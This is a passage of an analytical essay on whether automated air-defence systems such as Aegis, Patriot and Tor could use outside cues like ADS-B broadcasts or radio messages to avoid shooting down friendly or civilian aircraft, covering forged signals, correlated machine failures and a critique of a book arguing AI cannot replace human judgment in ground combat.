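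Certification is one way for people to exercise judgment before a system is in use rather than at the console. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if designers had set narrower criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, or if planners had routed aircraft around the batteries. Designers and planners could have made these decisions months or days ahead, when they had time to think.

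But people at the earlier stage can't use information that doesn't exist yet. The designers of Aegis could not have known that Flight 655 would leave 27 minutes late, but they could have provided a way for the ship to receive the actual departure time.

### Connecting the machine to the cue

Weapons already take in some information from beyond their own radar. Aegis ships receive tracks and friendly positions over Link 16, and C-RAM's software keeps a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. Many airliners also broadcast their identity and satellite-derived position over ADS-B, a signal that anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up.

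To add a cue like this, engineers need a source for it, a connection to that source, a way to match the message to a track, and a figure for how much it should change the odds. They can get all four for a scheduled flight. The software could compare each new track with the day's departures and apply the correction at once, without relying on a telephone call to an operator who may be too busy to listen.

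Flight PS752 shows how useful giving the machine the missing information could be. Because the Tor was misaligned, telling its operator to expect a departure might not have helped him. Software that received the airliner's broadcast position could have detected that the broadcast matched the unidentified target in distance, height and rate of climb, and differed only in direction. That pattern points to a misaligned launcher, which few operators would work out in 43 seconds.

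The connection that gives the machine this information can also fail. The communications problems on the Gettysburg and at the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would have kept information from software just as they kept it from the crews.

Other cues could not have been on any engineer's list. An employee of the manufacturer threw open a door and yelled at a Patriot crew not to shoot. A watch officer might mention that IFF has been unreliable since lunch, or a neighbour might know that a dead man's phone now belongs to his cousin. Engineers can add any one of these cues once they have thought of it, but they will always miss others, and those will cause the remaining errors. This is probably the best argument for keeping a person who can hear something unexpected and see why it matters.

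General-purpose AI weakens that argument. A language model can read "IFF is unreliable tonight" and work out that a silent track is less suspicious than usual, even though nobody built an input for that message. It could in principle apply that correction to every silent track on the screen. According to NDTV, the Pentagon is building a network of AI agents to give commanders "faster access to better information", but says human judgment remains central to every targeting decision. Nothing in the public accounts of the air-defence incidents described so far suggests that the track-labelling software used radio conversations.

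Such a model would still need a connection to the information. It could not have received the shout through the door without a microphone, or the analyst's note on the Minab school from a system with no link to the targeting database. It would also have to work out which ship and which aircraft "Stop shooting at us" referred to, which the people who heard it could not do. Testers also can't measure its error rate on the messages it is meant to handle, because nobody has thought of them yet. No person has passed such a test either, so this is a reason for caution with both.

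If the machine has already taken the message from air traffic control into account, an operator who overrides it because of the same message counts the evidence twice. Engineers wrote the rules for older systems such as Patriot by hand, so people can at least look up which inputs the software used. This is much harder with a model that learned its rules from data, so the display would need to list the messages the software had taken into account.

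### Forged cues

An enemy has reason to forge any cue that makes a battery hold fire. ADS-B has no encryption, so an attacker with a suitable transmitter can broadcast an airliner's identity from a drone. An attacker can also use a false military code to make an airliner look hostile. ARI gives an example from image recognition, where a few strips of tape made software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

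People can be deceived too. A caller who knows the right number and sounds like a controller may persuade a tired lieutenant, and software that imitates voices makes this easier. The lieutenant can ask a question the caller hasn't prepared for, or ring back on a known line. A language model could be set up to make the same checks.

Machines differ from human crews more in how their failures cluster than in how often they fail. Suppose an enemy has a trick that works half the time. About ten of twenty crews who judge separately will wrongly hold fire, while twenty batteries running the same program on the same signal will either all hold fire or all shoot. The average is the same, but only the shared program can leave a whole region undefended at once, and an enemy who captures a copy can find out beforehand whether the trick will work. Crews lose much of the advantage of judging separately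 if they all hear the same false message on a shared radio channel.

It is therefore sensible to treat an open signal as evidence but not as proof. A broadcast that matches both a filed flight plan and a radar track starting at the runway is far harder to forge than the broadcast alone.

### Whether the gap is structural

Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks better connections and software will not be enough. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work in the air or at sea, but that in close combat on the ground AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do". A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He writes that soldiers infer intent from context and social cues, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He rejects the view of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google,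 and others that more data and computing power will overcome this limit.

His own story fits this claim poorly. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to shoot, they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Human judgment failed there despite plenty of context. He draws the lesson that a person must remain responsible, but the story is little evidence that a person would be more accurate.

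He also goes too far in calling the sky structured and predictable, since most of the mistaken shots in the earlier cases happened there.

If by judgment he means reading a scene correctly, researchers can test soldiers and software on the same scenes, and the results may change as the software improves. ARI, which also wants a human in the loop, makes only this weaker claim, under the heading that the technology is "not there yet". If he means answering for a death, software can't acquire judgment by becoming more accurate. That may be a good reason to require a person, but it isn't a reason to expect fewer wrong shots.

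Ramos concedes that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. But all the inputs he had agreed, so the AI would have needed another input that conflicted with them. The obvious candidate is the position of his own men. A tracker on each squad could have sent it to the software, and engineers could easily have listed it beforehand as a needed input.
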